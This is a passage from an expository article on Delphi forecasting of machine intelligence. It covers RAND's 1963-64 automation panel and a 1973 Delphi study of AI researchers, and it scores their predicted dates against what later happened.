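# Delphi and cross-impact forecasts of machine intelligence: methods, predictions and track record

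## How a Delphi study turns expert opinion into a date

In a Delphi study, a panel of experts anonymously answers the same questions several times, seeing a summary of the whole panel's answers before each new round. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation whose main customer was the US Air Force, developed the method in the 1950s. When the question is about a future technology, each expert usually estimates the year by which the event has an even chance of having happened, and the panel's forecast is the median of those years. Since 1963, forecasters have used such panels to ask when machines would translate languages, interpret medical symptoms, drive cars or match human intelligence. A companion technique, cross-impact analysis, adjusts the probability of each event in a set according to whether the others occur.

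### Why RAND wanted an alternative to the meeting

The Air Force had to plan around weapons that did not yet exist. Nicholas Rescher, a philosopher who worked at RAND in the mid-1950s, describes two ways to make such forecasts in *Studies in 20th Century Philosophy* (2005). One can model the process formally, as economic forecasters do, or ask well-informed people, which is how bookmakers set racetrack odds and doctors reach a prognosis. RAND judged formal models impracticable for military questions, so it turned to expert opinion.

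RAND's Norman Dalkey set out the problem with relying on opinion in a paper for a 1967 symposium, printed in the Air Force Office of Scientific Research's *Long Range Forecasting Methodology*. Equally competent people are likely to give different answers to the same question, and an official who has to make a decision cannot act on all of them. Choosing one adviser hides the disagreement without settling it. The traditional remedy is a committee, but Dalkey thought psychologists had by then done much to discredit committees. Their studies suggested that the member who talks most has a large say in the group's view, and that influence over the group has no significant correlation with competence in the subject. Dalkey also complained of "noise", the irrelevant or repetitive talk that obscures the useful part of a discussion, and of the pressure on members to reach agreement for its own sake.

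The method developed over about a decade. By Rescher's account, a 1949 RAND paper on predicting social and technological events interested Olaf Helmer, a logician there, and in 1952 Helmer and Dalkey used expert judgment to study future bombing requirements. RAND code-named its prediction work Project Delphi, after the Greek oracle.

Helmer and Rescher (1959) published the theory afterwards, in *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences*. They argued that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure in an exact science, so the law that accounts for the last eclipse also gives the date of the next. In the inexact sciences, the two can differ in structure. RAND's reissue of the paper, catalogued as Helmer-Hirschberg and Rescher (1960), puts engineering, medicine and most of the social sciences in this class. A doctor may predict the course of an illness well without a complete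 theory of it, so systematic expert judgment may still be useful in a field that lacks such a theory. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, reported an experiment with the procedure in a management journal and stated its aim, which was to obtain the most reliable consensus of a group of experts through a series of detailed questionnaires with feedback in between.

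The 1959 argument justifies using expert judgment, but it does not show that experts can date inventions accurately, and RAND's forecasters did not claim that it did. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) argued on practical grounds that since governments already rely on intuition to plan schools, cities and weapons decades ahead, they might as well collect that intuition carefully until a proper theory is available.

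### The four features

Rowe and Wright's (2001) review of the method, *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, lists four features that a procedure must have to count as Delphi. Each addresses a particular fault of meetings.

**Anonymity** is meant to reduce social pressure. Panellists fill in questionnaires privately and do not learn who gave which answer, so they cannot defer to famous or forceful members of the panel.

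**Repeated rounds** let panellists revise their estimates without losing face. In each round, the whole panel answers a questionnaire and then receives a summary of the replies. A panellist can privately write 2010 in one round and 2020 in the next, whereas someone who has defended a date aloud in front of colleagues finds it hard to back down.

**Controlled feedback** is the summary of estimates and reasons that the organisers send back to the panel before the next round. Dalkey meant it chiefly to reduce noise. It also gives quiet and loud members equal weight, since the summary includes everyone's estimate.

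The organisers summarise the group's opinion by reporting the median or mean of the final answers, so the experts don't have to agree on a joint statement. Dalkey regarded a spread of opinion in the last round as the normal outcome.

Practice has been looser than this list. Linstone and Turoff (1975), who edited the standard handbook, *The Delphi Method*, chose not to define Delphi in detail. They called it "a method for structuring a group communication process", which also covers budgeting or town planning exercises that forecast nothing, and considered it more an art than a science. At RAND itself, Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, wanted people to stop using Delphi until experiments had put its principles on a scientific footing.

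### One item, from first question to last

Gordon and Helmer recorded in unusual detail how a single item moves through the rounds. Their panel on scientific breakthroughs answered four questionnaires, spaced about two months apart.

The opening questionnaire asked panellists to name breakthroughs they thought were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, without giving them a list of inventions. The organisers sorted the replies and merged the duplicates, which left 49 items, including one on drugs that control personality.

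In the second questionnaire, the organisers returned the list and asked the panel to estimate the probability that each item would happen in each of a series of periods, the last of them open-ended. They used each respondent's probabilities to calculate a 50% year, the year by which that person gave the item an even chance of having happened. They then sorted the panel's 50% years and found the median, or middle year. The lower and upper quartiles cut off the earliest and latest quarters of the answers, and the quartile range between them was used to measure disagreement. For the drugs, the median was 2050 and the quartile range ran from 1984 to 2050.

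That was far too wide to call a consensus, and the organisers suspected that panellists had read the question differently. In the third questionnaire, they tightened the wording and asked people with unusually early or late dates to explain themselves. The median dropped to 2000. In the fourth, they tightened the wording again and told the panel that the majority expected the drugs by 2000, while a minority expected a much longer wait because research had barely begun and public disapproval would slow it down. The final median was 1983, with a quartile range of 1980 to 2000.

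In that last move the median went 17 years earlier, even though the only argument on the page was for a later date. Changes in wording probably explain much of this, and the panel's membership also changed between questionnaires. Commenting on the previous round, Gordon and Helmer only conjectured that the sharper questions had narrowed the range, and they were even less sure what had moved the medians. The organisers' judgment also mattered, because after the second questionnaire they announced a consensus on 10 of the 49 items and chose 17 of the remaining 39 for further questions.

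Later studies often simplify this process. Rowe and Wright note that organisers commonly write the list themselves and ask for a single date instead of a probability for each period. The accepted practice is to stop once the answers have settled, and Rowe and Wright think three structured rounds are generally enough.

### The arithmetic, with an invented panel

In this invented example, seven experts estimate in 2000 when a machine will take dictation in a busy office as accurately as a trained typist. Respondent D gives a 10% chance to 2001–2005, 20% to 2006–2010, 40% to 2011–2015, 20% to 2016–2025, and 10% to "later or never". D's cumulative probability is therefore 30% by the end of 2010 and 70% by the end of 2015. It reaches 50% halfway between those dates, so D's 50% year is 2013. The organisers repeat this calculation for the other six experts.

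| Respondent (invented) | 50% year, round 1 | 50% year, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2006 | 2009 |
| B | 2008 | 2010 |
| C | 2010 | 2011 |
| D | 2013 | 2014 |
| E | 2016 | 2016 |
| F | 2025 | 2020 |
| G | 2045 | 2040 |
| **Median** | **2013** | **2014** |
| **Quartile range** | **2008–2025** | **2010–2020** |

With seven answers, the median is the fourth in order, and the quartiles are by the usual convention the second and sixth. The median of the first-round answers is 2013, but G's answer of 2045 pulls the mean up to between 2017 and 2018. If G had written "never", the median would still be 2013, but there would be no mean. This is why studies of distant dates almost always report medians.

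A's and G's answers fall outside the quartile range, so the organisers ask them for reasons. A replies that a laboratory prototype already copes with one speaker in a quiet room. G replies that offices are noisy, that several people talk at once, and that nobody has made much progress on that part of the problem. The whole panel receives both replies without names, together with the median and quartiles, and answers again.

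In the second round the quartile range shrinks from 17 years to 10, while the median hardly moves. A has evidently accepted the point about noise. F may have been persuaded by A's prototype, or may simply have felt uncomfortable so far from everyone else, and F's new estimate would be the same either way. Such narrowing is normal. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, found that opinions converged markedly in most cases. Convergence on a date is not in itself evidence that the date is right.

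### Other ways of pooling opinion

**A one-round survey** is the method most easily mistaken for a Delphi study, since both end in a median and a quartile range. In a survey, the experts answer once and never see each other's answers. Run as a survey, the invented study above would have stopped at its first column, and the other experts would not have seen G's remark about noisy offices. However, the group could not have influenced F's answer.

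A face-to-face panel lets people question each other directly, but it exposes them to the pressures that Delphi tries to remove. The Nominal Group Technique is a compromise between the two, in which members give private estimates, discuss them aloud and then make their final estimates in private. From a body of experiments they consider uneven, Rowe and Wright conclude that Delphi does substantially better than ordinary meetings and somewhat better than pooled individual answers.

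In **a prediction market**, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, and the price serves as a running estimate of the event's probability. Unlike a Delphi study, it has no panel or rounds. Traders get some feedback from the price, which they can always see, but they don't have to explain their trades. They also risk money, which may discourage careless answers. However, a contract that pays out in forty years ties that money up until then, and somebody must be able to rule on whether the event took place.

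**Trend extrapolation** requires no poll. The forecaster extends the curve of a measured series, such as population or computer speed. Gordon and Helmer thought this was usually fairly reliable for five to ten years ahead. Beyond that, they expected judgment to matter more, partly because a curve leaves out inventions that break with existing technology. Delphi has a similar weakness, and Gordon and Helmer conceded that a panel cannot be expected to foresee the truly unexpected. The two methods can also give different forecasts. In the same 1964 study, the population panel's forecast was well below an extension of past growth.

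### What would count as being right

A milestone is a described capability or event whose date a panel is asked to forecast. A resolution criterion is the stated test for deciding whether the milestone has been reached. Many early items described a milestone but had no resolution criterion. "Automated language translators" appears on Gordon and Helmer's list of breakthroughs with no indication of how good the translation must be, so two honest readers could disagree about whether it had happened. Another of their items, a machine that "comprehends" standard IQ tests and scores above 150, is much better because it includes a required score and they specified that comprehending meant being able to respond to questions printed in English. Rescher raises the same difficulty about RAND's forecasts in general and compares it to judging Nostradamus. A prediction can be scored only if it is detailed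 enough for you to tell whether it came true.

Even with a perfect criterion, a 50% year is an odd thing to score. A respondent who gives 2014 as the 50% year for the hypothetical dictation machine is saying that it is as likely to arrive after that date as before it. If the panel's median is 2014, arrival in 2018 therefore does not show that the panel was wrong by four years, and arrival in 2011 would not contradict the forecast either.

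One can test calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gave 50% years for twenty milestones and all those years have passed, about ten of the milestones should have been reached in time. If only three were, the forecast dates were too early, and if seventeen were, they were too late. Gordon and Helmer also asked for 90% years on some items, which give a sharper test because only about one milestone in ten should still be outstanding when its 90% year arrives.

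The quartile range measures how much the panelists' answers differ, so it is not a margin of error. If seven people all answered 2014, the range would be zero, however unsure each of them was. Scoring only the milestones that have already happened also biases the results, because it leaves out the late ones. Milestones from the same study are rarely independent tests. If twenty of them all depend on cheaper computers, one mistake about the price of computers will make all twenty forecasts too early or too late.

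## RAND's 1963-64 automation panel and what became of its forecasts

Gordon and Helmer's study of 1963–64 was the first large Delphi study to forecast dates for intelligent machines. One of its six panels covered automation, and its final list had 25 developments, including automatic translation, household robots, self-driving cars and a machine that does well on IQ tests. The median dates for 24 of them have passed, so nearly the whole list can now be compared with what happened.

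### The people who answered

The six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 of them returned at least one questionnaire between June 1963 and January 1964. RAND employed 35 of the 82 and retained another seven as consultants, so just over half had ties to the organisation that ran the study. The outsiders included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, the physicist Dennis Gabor and the mathematician Richard Hamming. By profession, the respondents were 20 engineers, 17 physical scientists, 14 mathematicians and logicians, 12 economists, nine social scientists, five writers, four operations analysts and one military officer, with computing not listed as a separate profession.

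Each of the six panels was sent four questionnaires, one per round, and the organisers got back 348, an average of 14.5 per panel per round. Panel membership was not fixed. Every respondent received all six panels' questionnaires, with their own panel's on coloured paper. Some also answered other panels' questionnaires and were counted as members of those panels from then on.

Ten people replied to the automation panel's first questionnaire, ten to its second, 15 to its third and 19 to its fourth. Gordon and Helmer reported participation as percentages, which fit a total of 26 people. Four of the 26 answered every questionnaire, and 11 answered only one. Changes in the panel's median may therefore be partly due to newcomers.

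### From "the most significant intelligence on earth" to an IQ test

The second questionnaire asked the automation panel for probabilities on a long list of developments that its members had suggested. One was computing machines "becoming the most significant intelligence on earth". Opinions varied so widely that the upper quartile was "never", meaning that about a quarter of respondents did not expect it to happen.

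The organisers had put an almost identical item to the science panel, whose consensus was that computers would not become the most significant source of intelligence for decades, if ever. The organisers did not pursue the item with the scientists, and it is missing from the 31 breakthroughs on that panel's final chart.

The automation panel's third questionnaire replaced the original item with one about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median forecast was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. The fourth questionnaire specified that "comprehend" meant only the ability to respond to printed English questions, possibly with diagrams. The median forecast was then 1990, with quartiles of 1984 and 2000.

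Gordon and Helmer presented this sequence as an illustration of what clearer wording can achieve, and thought the figures "speak for themselves". It's hard to agree, because the first change replaced the question. A machine could score 150 on an IQ test, as a clever teenager can, without being the most significant intelligence on earth. The upper quartile's drop from "never" to 2025 is therefore poor evidence that anyone changed their mind. The science panel, a largely separate group, provides a rough check. It also answered "decades, if ever" to the original wording, which suggests that the late dates were tied to the wording and not to the particular people.

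The shift between the last two questionnaires is harder to explain, since the item stayed nearly the same while the upper quartile moved 25 years earlier. The note in brackets probably contributed, because it removed a reason to answer "never" for anyone who believed that no machine can really comprehend anything. But the fourth questionnaire also included a minority argument that the machine would arrive within twenty years, because researchers would by then have solved general pattern recognition, and this may have persuaded some respondents. There were also 19 replies instead of 15, so at least four respondents had not answered the previous questionnaire.

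The organisers could have separated these causes only by putting the old and new wordings to the same people in the same round, which they did not do. They admitted that they could not show that rewording had generally worked. My best guess is that wording explains most of the first change and a mixture of causes explains the second. Surveys of human-level AI later had the same difficulty, as small changes in the definition moved the forecast date.

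### How far the panels converged

To measure convergence, Gordon and Helmer divided each repeated item's final quartile range by its original one. Across the science, automation, space and weapons panels, the median ratio was almost exactly 5/8, so a range of 16 years typically shrank to 10. The automation panel converged least, with a ratio of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for space, 0.61 for weapons and 0.60 for science.

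Turnover does not explain the difference. Only about 8% of the science panel's participants answered all four questionnaires, against 15% in automation and 40% in weapons, yet the science and weapons panels' forecasts narrowed by almost the same amount. Nearly half of the science panel's participants answered only once, so some of the narrowing must have come from something other than participants revising their answers. Newcomers to the later rounds saw the existing range before giving their first answer, and the organisers had made several of the questions more precise.

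Agreement can also arise where there is no fact to agree on. The book *Delphi Critique* illustrates this "specious consensus" with the autokinetic effect, in which people in a dark room converge on how far a stationary point of light has moved. Whether Delphi feedback generally makes panels more accurate is a separate dispute. Gordon and Helmer called it a moot point whether their procedure produced a better consensus than a round-table discussion would have.

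The final interquartile ranges followed a surprisingly regular pattern. On average, the range was about as wide as the distance from 1964 to the median date, and the median lay about a third of the way along it. If the median was *x* years ahead, the lower quartile was about two thirds of *x* years ahead and the upper quartile about five thirds of *x*. For an event with a median of 2000, 36 years ahead, this gives quartiles of 1988 and 2024.

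This rule gives a range of about 1981 to 2007 for the IQ-test machine. The actual range, 1984 to 2000, was narrower, so the panel agreed more than usual on a forecast that turned out to be decades too early.

The science and automation panels both considered direct connection of the brain to a computer, or "man-machine symbiosis", defined as a link that would enable people to extend their intelligence. The automation panel's median date was 2010, with quartiles of 1985 and 2600, while the scientists' was 2020, with quartiles of 1990 and "never". Opinions differed far more within each panel than the ten years between the medians. The 2600 quartile can hardly be read as a date, and Gordon and Helmer themselves warned that precise dates beyond 2020 had little meaning and compressed that part of their charts.

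For events that the science, automation and space panels gave at least an even chance of happening by 2000, the median 90% year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the median 50% year. If a panel gave an event a 50% chance of happening within ten years, it usually gave it a 90% chance of happening within about 18.

### Scoring ten of the forecasts

Gordon and Helmer printed exact medians for only a few automation items, but their bar chart lists all the items in order of median date, so the printed medians set limits for the others. For example, the median for automatic translation, the tenth item, must lie between those for air traffic control, the second (1974), and automatic management decisions, the twelfth (1979). The table gives these limits where there is no printed median. The dates and criteria in its last two columns are judgments, since the panel supplied a proper test for only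 one of the ten items.

| Item | Median (printed quartiles) | When met | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores linked to banks to check credit and record sales | 1974–1979 | About 1980 | Electronic card checks in ordinary use |
| Office automation displacing 25% of the workforce | 1974–1979 | Cannot be scored | No agreed way of counting the displaced |
| Automated looking up of legal information | 1974–1979 | 1973 | Commercial computer search of the full text of cases |
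| Automatic translator with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | Late 2010s | Mostly grammatical output on general text in major languages |
| Automatic management decisions in industrial and national planning | 1979 (1977–1997) | Cannot be scored | Common in scheduling, but not in national planning |
| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | 1979–1990 | 1970s for narrow tasks, 2020s for general ones | Useful reading of a patient's symptoms |
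| Widespread robot services, including housework and refuse collection | 1979–1990 | Not met | Robots doing a range of chores in ordinary homes |
| Machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 (1984–2000) | Mid-2020s | Answers printed questions, including diagrams, at that level |
| Automated highways and adaptive automobile autopilots | 1990–2010 | Partly, since 2020 | Driverless taxis in some cities, but no automated highway network |
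| Brain-computer symbiosis | 2010 (1985–2600) | Not met | A link that extends a healthy person's intelligence |

The panel's forecasts were most accurate for storing, finding and sending records. Commercial legal search began in 1973, slightly ahead of the forecast, and electronic links between shops and banks arrived roughly on time. The items that came late required a machine to handle open-ended language or to move around among people and objects. For example, the panel expected legal search and grammatical translation in the same five-year period, but they arrived more than forty years apart. This pattern is based on only ten items, chosen for their interest to readers of AI forecasts.

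The **translation** forecast looks more accurate if one ignores the dates. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short retrospective for RAND, counts automated translators among the many predictions that came true. That is fair if the only question is whether they eventually arrived, but the forecast also included a date. The science panel had also considered translators, without any requirement about grammar, and expected them between 1971 and 1975. Neither panel seems to have considered translation especially hard.

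The office automation forecast is unusable because its wording is ambiguous. It predicted the displacement of 25% of the "current work force", which could mean office workers or all workers, and "displacement" could mean unemployment or a move to another job. Bauman notes that robotics has eliminated some jobs, but that is a much weaker claim than the one the panel put a date on.

Whether the **medical interpretation** forecast came true depends on how much the word "symptoms" covers. The second questionnaire had listed automated diagnosis separately, so the panel presumably meant something easier than replacing the doctor. On that reading the forecast was sound, because computer programs could interpret particular kinds of medical data by the 1970s. A minority of the panel argued that it could take longer because some symptoms are difficult to quantify, and because bacteria and viruses adapt,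 so someone would have to keep revising the machine's rules. The first objection was a good one against the programs of the time, but it has less force against current language models, which accept symptoms described in ordinary words.

**The IQ-test machine** has the best criterion on the list, though it is still open to dispute. Current AI models can read a printed test in English and interpret its diagrams, so they meet the panel's definition of comprehension. A score above 150 is harder to establish. Only about one person in 2,300 scores that high on the usual scale, so a test standardised on two or three thousand people will have about one such person in its sample. Published test questions may also have been in a model's training data, so a strict judge would want a new test given under controlled conditions. On a plain reading of the criterion, machines seem to have met it around the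 mid-2020s, some 35 years after the panel's median forecast and 25 years after its upper quartile.

The panel's forecasts for **robots** and **autopilots** each combined several things. The robot forecast covered refuse collectors, "household slaves" and sewer inspectors. Robot vacuum cleaners have been on sale since the early 2000s, but they only clean floors and are not general household servants. The autopilot forecast combined a self-driving car with a road built to guide it. Developers have made progress on self-driving cars largely without such roads.

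The panel specified that **brain-computer symbiosis** would extend intelligence. Experimental implants have let paralysed people control a cursor through a direct link between brain and computer, but they restore a lost ability rather than extend intelligence.

One other forecast is very hard to score. The panel expected production lines to turn out computers with "motivation by education" between 1979 and 1990. A reader in 2026 may think this fairly describes AI models that companies first build and then train to behave in certain ways, but it is impossible to tell whether the panel had anything like this in mind.

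### Were the dates too early?

Eight of the ten items in the table can be scored. Two arrived by about their 50% years, or three if narrow medical programs count, whereas a well-calibrated panel would have had about four. That gap is weak evidence of poor calibration. If the eight items were independent, a well-calibrated panel would have two or fewer arrive by their 50% years about 14% of the time, and three or fewer about 36% of the time. The items were not independent, so the evidence is even weaker than these figures suggest.

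The panel's forecasts look worse when judged by their 90% years. Applying the typical ratio of 1.8 gives a 90% year between 1982 and 1991 for the translator, between 1991 and 2011 for the robots, and about 2011 for the IQ-test machine. None of the three had arrived by then. A well-calibrated panel should have missed fewer than one, on average, of the six scorable items whose estimated 90% years have certainly passed. Because these years are estimated from a general ratio, the panel's own figures for the three items may have been later. Still, the main fault seems to have been overconfidence. The panel could reasonably think in 1964 that translation might take ten or fifteen years, but it had much less reason to be nearly sure that it would take no more than fifty.

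The panel also underestimated some developments. The second questionnaire's suggestions included personal "pocket" high-speed computers, but these do not appear in the final 25. The last item on the chart, after international agreements on a guaranteed economic minimum (median 2024), was centralised and possibly random wire tapping. By the fourth questionnaire, a majority thought this would never happen. The US National Security Agency's bulk collection of telephone records, which became public in 2013, comes close, although it gathered records of calls rather than recordings.

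At least one of the six panels underestimated the pace of change. Bauman points out that the population forecast was about 80 years too slow, since the study expected about 8 billion people by 2100 and there were already 7.8 billion in 2020. The early dates for automation are therefore hard to blame on the Delphi procedure alone, because the same procedure, used at the same time and with some of the same people, gave a date for population that was far too late.

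### From separate dates to a picture of the future

Gordon and Helmer combined the six panels' results into short sketches of the world in 1984, 2000 and 2100. In the 1984 sketch, automatic translators assist worldwide communication and machines make some management decisions. By 2000, automation has progressed from menial robot services to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines".

This is a risky way to use a Delphi study. An item whose median falls just before 2000 is only slightly more likely than not to have happened by then. If a sketch contained ten such items and they were independent, the chance of all ten happening would be about one in a thousand. Real items are not independent, which may raise or lower the chance, but the panels had not estimated how one event would affect another. The organisers were more careful about 2100, and said they were recording what thoughtful people found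 conceivable.

The sketch of 2000 includes a universal language that has evolved through automated communication. By the fourth questionnaire, most of the automation panel thought such a language was possible but did not expect it to develop, because automatic translation would make it unnecessary. The forecast for translation therefore affected the forecast for a universal language, but the sketch does not account for this. In his later work on cross-impact analysis, Gordon tried to address such connections.

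The panel gave more thought to the effects of automation on work. Almost everyone regarded unemployment caused by automation as a very serious problem. A third expected social upheaval, while the majority thought governments could avoid severe disruption by acting in time. The panellists proposed ten measures and rated each for effectiveness, desirability and probability. They rated retraining and new kinds of employment highly, and laws to protect household and service jobs lowest.

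Gordon and Helmer noticed that the three ratings were highly correlated, so the panel tended to like the same measures it thought would work and expected to see adopted. That may be because governments tend to adopt good ideas. It may also be because people struggle to separate what they want from what they expect, which would be a problem for the panel's forecast dates too.

One respondent rejected the premise, writing in the margin that the level of technology has no relation to the level of employment. The questionnaire asked for dates and ratings and had no obvious place for such a comment, but the organisers printed it in an appendix.

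### What the organisers thought had gone wrong

The report lists many faults in its own procedure, several of which bear directly on the automation forecasts. Gordon and Helmer blamed the unstable membership partly on the two-month gaps between questionnaires, which also meant that opinions could change simply because time had passed and the respondents knew more. They wanted to cut the gaps to one month and suggested some kind of contract to keep people on a panel.

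They thought that many of their questions, "perhaps even a majority", were ambiguous. Some ambiguity seemed unavoidable to them, because respondents would not put up with questions written like legal documents. But they admitted that they had sometimes asked for the date of an event that was bound to happen gradually. The questions about office automation and translation have this problem. Translation improved over decades, and no particular year stands out. One respondent complained that two people could agree on every aspect of technology and still give answers at opposite ends of the range because they had understood the question differently.

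Another weakness was that each panel covered too much ground for anyone to be equally competent on all of it. An expert on computers might have known little about tax collection, and vice versa. Volunteers from other panels diluted the answers further. Gordon and Helmer preferred to keep asking every respondent every question, but to have them rate their own competence on each item. They left open how to compare respondents' self-ratings and how much weight to give them.

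Some panellists objected that the median was unfair to people with unusual views, who might be right. The organisers replied that Delphi in principle rejects an outlying opinion only when its holder fails to justify it to the others. They conceded that they had not followed this principle, and that they should have pressed harder for reasons and let the panel criticise those reasons, even if it took another round. For the IQ-test machine, the final questionnaire gave a reason for an early date, but the panel had no further round in which to answer it.

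The most theoretical objection was that a forecast can change the thing it forecasts. A confident prediction about the economy might come true because it encourages businesses to invest, while a prediction that the United States would lose the race to the Moon might prompt the country to make the effort needed to win. One panellist argued that this made forecasting circular, since it is unclear what probability a respondent should give if announcing it would change it.

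Gordon and Helmer answered mathematically. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that the event happens if the organisers announce a probability of *x*. A forecast *x*₀ is consistent if *f*(*x*₀) = *x*₀, because it is then still correct after it is announced. Suppose an announcement discourages the event, with *f*(*x*) = 0.6 − 0.4*x*. Without any discouragement the probability would be 60%, but announcing 60% would reduce it to 36%. The consistent forecast is about 43%, because announcing that figure gives a probability of about 43%.

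If *f* changes smoothly and always gives a value between 0 and 1, its curve must cross the line on which the announced and actual probabilities are equal, so there is at least one such point. There is exactly one when announcements discourage the event, but there may be several when they encourage it, with no mathematical basis for choosing among them.

This refutes the charge of logical circularity, but a respondent could still shade an answer to influence events. Gordon and Helmer accepted that someone might have to choose between "what he thinks is right and what he thinks is true". They doubted that publishing their own forecasts would affect history.

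### The 1969 repeat

Gordon returned to the subject at the Institute for the Future (IFTF), which Helmer had helped to found. IFTF's archive dates his report with R. H. Ament, *Forecasts of Some Technological and Scientific Developments and Their Societal Consequences*, to September 1969. Ament published a comparison of the 1964 and 1969 forecasts in 1970.

Repeating a panel after five years can be informative long before the milestones fall due. Suppose one panel in 1964 expects a machine in 1984, and another in 1969 expects it in 1989. Both put the machine twenty years away, so the experts see it as no closer after five years of research. If the second panel also says 1984, progress has gone about as the first expected. That agreement would still be evidence only that expert opinion was stable. Comparing panels in 1969 could not have revealed that grammatical translation was nearly half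 a century away.

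## The 1973 Delphi study of AI researchers and other computing forecasts of its time

Four AI researchers ran a Delphi study of their own field ten years after RAND questioned its mixed group of engineers, economists and writers. Oscar Firschein and Martin Fischler worked at the Lockheed Research Laboratory in Palo Alto, and Stephen Coles and Jay Tenenbaum worked at the Stanford Research Institute. They asked 41 AI experts when machines such as a voice-operated typewriter or a robot tutor would exist, and what effects they would have.

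Firschein, Fischler and colleagues presented the results in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973) at the field's international conference that year. The conference devoted three sessions to AI's funding, applications and impact, according to *Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence* (1973). Firschein and colleagues assumed that machines were "still remote" from an intelligence comparable to human thought, and they asked about products that might come much sooner.

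### Products for an imaginary company

The organisers looked at existing machines and current research, worked out what abilities computers might gain, and listed 21 products that could use those abilities. They tested the list at a workshop of a local engineering society, where the participants played consultants to a company called International Artificial Intelligence Products, Inc. The company had hired some of the best people in the field and had to decide what to make.

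The organisers later described the study for engineers in IEEE Spectrum (1974). The workshop judged at least 13 of the products feasible and likely to be available within 15 years, including a "machine-animal symbiont" that would use an animal's brain and visual system. The scenario probably encouraged this optimism, since a company that had already spent its capital on AI researchers would probably want products it could build.

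The Delphi study ran alongside the workshop. Its panellists spent about five hours each on three rounds of questions. For each product, they estimated dates for a prototype and a commercial version, and rated how possible and desirable its applications and social effects were. The organisers had tested a draft on Delphi specialists, including some at the Institute for the Future, and changed several questions as a result. They also recommended interviewing panellists between rounds, because people mention things in conversation that they would not write on a form.

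IEEE Spectrum printed the expected prototype dates for nine products, in rounded form, and left out the commercial dates. The last two columns of this table are judgments about what happened.

| Product | Prototype expected | Working prototype | Ordinary commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification by voice, fingerprint or face | Late 1970s | 1970s, for fingerprints | 1980s for fingerprints, 2010s for faces |
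| Order taker that understands and answers spoken questions | About 1980 | About 1980, with small vocabularies | Late 1990s |
| Industrial robot with eye–hand coordination | About 1980 | About 1980, for restricted jobs | 1980s, for restricted jobs |
| Diagnostician that takes data directly from patients | About 1980 | 1970s for narrow tasks, 2020s for general ones | Since 2018, for a few conditions |
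| Universal game player | 1980 | 2017, at master level | None as a separate product |
| Robot tutor close to a human teacher's level | Early 1980s | Early 2020s | Mid-2020s |
| Automated intelligence system that monitors incoming data and draws inferences | Early 1980s | Early 2020s | Mid-2020s |
| Talking typewriter | Mid-1980s | Mid-2010s | Late 2010s |
| Computer-controlled artificial organs | Mid-1980s | 1982, for the heart only | 2000s, for some patients awaiting a heart transplant |

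On a generous reading, four of the nine prototypes arrived roughly on time, or five if an artificial heart is enough for the last row. If the dates are read as the years by which each prototype had a 50% chance of arriving, a well-calibrated panel should get about half of them right, as this one did. However, IEEE Spectrum pictured only products that the workshop had already judged feasible, which may have left out harder ones. A strict scorer could also reject the robot, because the description called for inspection and assembly in a wide variety of factories.

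The size of the errors is more damaging, because the game player, tutor, intelligence system and typewriter all arrived 30 to 40 years later than predicted, though the experts had expected them within only seven to 12 years. The experts' main fault, like that of RAND's automation panel, seems to have been overconfidence.

The machines that arrived on time had modest predecessors. By 1974, engineers could build an order taker for about 500 items, and General Motors had demonstrated a robot that used vision to line up a wheel with its studs. Identification systems could distinguish perhaps 50 to 100 faces, fingerprints or voices. Researchers could therefore build a prototype by improving something that already worked, often in a setting they controlled. The machines that arrived late had to cope with much less predictable input. The game player, for example, was supposed to learn a new game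 from somebody teaching it, as a human opponent does. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which mastered chess, Go and shogi in 2017, still learned by playing against itself instead.

The organisers understood these difficulties. They wrote that no program could find its own best way to represent a problem, and that theorem-proving programs slowed down as they acquired more facts. Their example for language was a complaint about a car, a toy and a driveway in which "it" keeps changing its meaning, so a listener needs to know a great deal about cars and driveways to follow the complaint. They also thought a computer could not separate continuous speech into words without knowing the structure of the language, and often the meaning. Yet the panel expected an accurate talking typewriter within about 12 years. Perhaps panellists based their dates on the parts of each machine they knew how to improve, and allowed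 too little time for those that nobody knew how to build.

### Why ask for two dates?

A forecast of when a machine will be "available", such as the workshop's 15-year forecast, conflates whether engineers can build it with whether anybody will buy it. Suppose a spoken order taker works in a laboratory in 1980 and goes on sale in 1997. A forecast of 1988 is then eight years too late for the prototype and nine years too early for the product, and a scorer has to decide which one the forecaster meant.

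With separate dates, a scorer can check the first against a demonstration and the second against sales, and can see where a forecast went wrong. Researchers had small order takers working about when the panel expected, but it took much longer to make speech recognition cheap and reliable enough for ordinary callers. For the typewriter, the research itself took decades longer than expected.

The prototype and commercial dates for a product still need to be scored against the same criterion. The typewriter had a good one, which was to keep up with normal speech and make no more errors than a human typist. Companies sold dictation software for continuous speech in the late 1990s, well before any machine met that standard. A scorer who only checked whether dictation software was on sale would conclude that the commercial product arrived almost 20 years before the prototype. The order taker has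 a weaker criterion because its description does not specify the size of the catalogue. Engineers could already build one for 500 items when the article appeared, so one reader could say the prototype was early while another could require it to handle a department store's entire stock.

The panel's views on social effects are harder still to score. Panellists thought it very possible that talking typewriters would displace secretaries or change their work considerably. They expected automated order takers to displace some workers and change people's shopping habits. Much of this happened, but through different technology than the panel expected. Managers learned to type their own letters on personal computers, and shoppers placed orders on websites by typing and clicking.

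The study also had panellists rate their own expertise, as RAND's organisers had recommended. Firschein and colleagues found that experts tended to rate themselves modestly while novices inflated their ratings, so the ratings clustered around "moderately expert". If everyone gives themselves the same rating, weighting by expertise doesn't change the average, and if a novice claims four out of five and an expert claims three, the novice gets a third more influence. The organisers tried to correct the ratings with a technique developed by Andrew Lipinski of the Institute for the Future, but doubted that any valid solution existed. Some panellists also disliked the Delphi method and answered half-heartedly, because revising the questionnaire did not seem worth the effort.

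### Michie's poll on human-level intelligence

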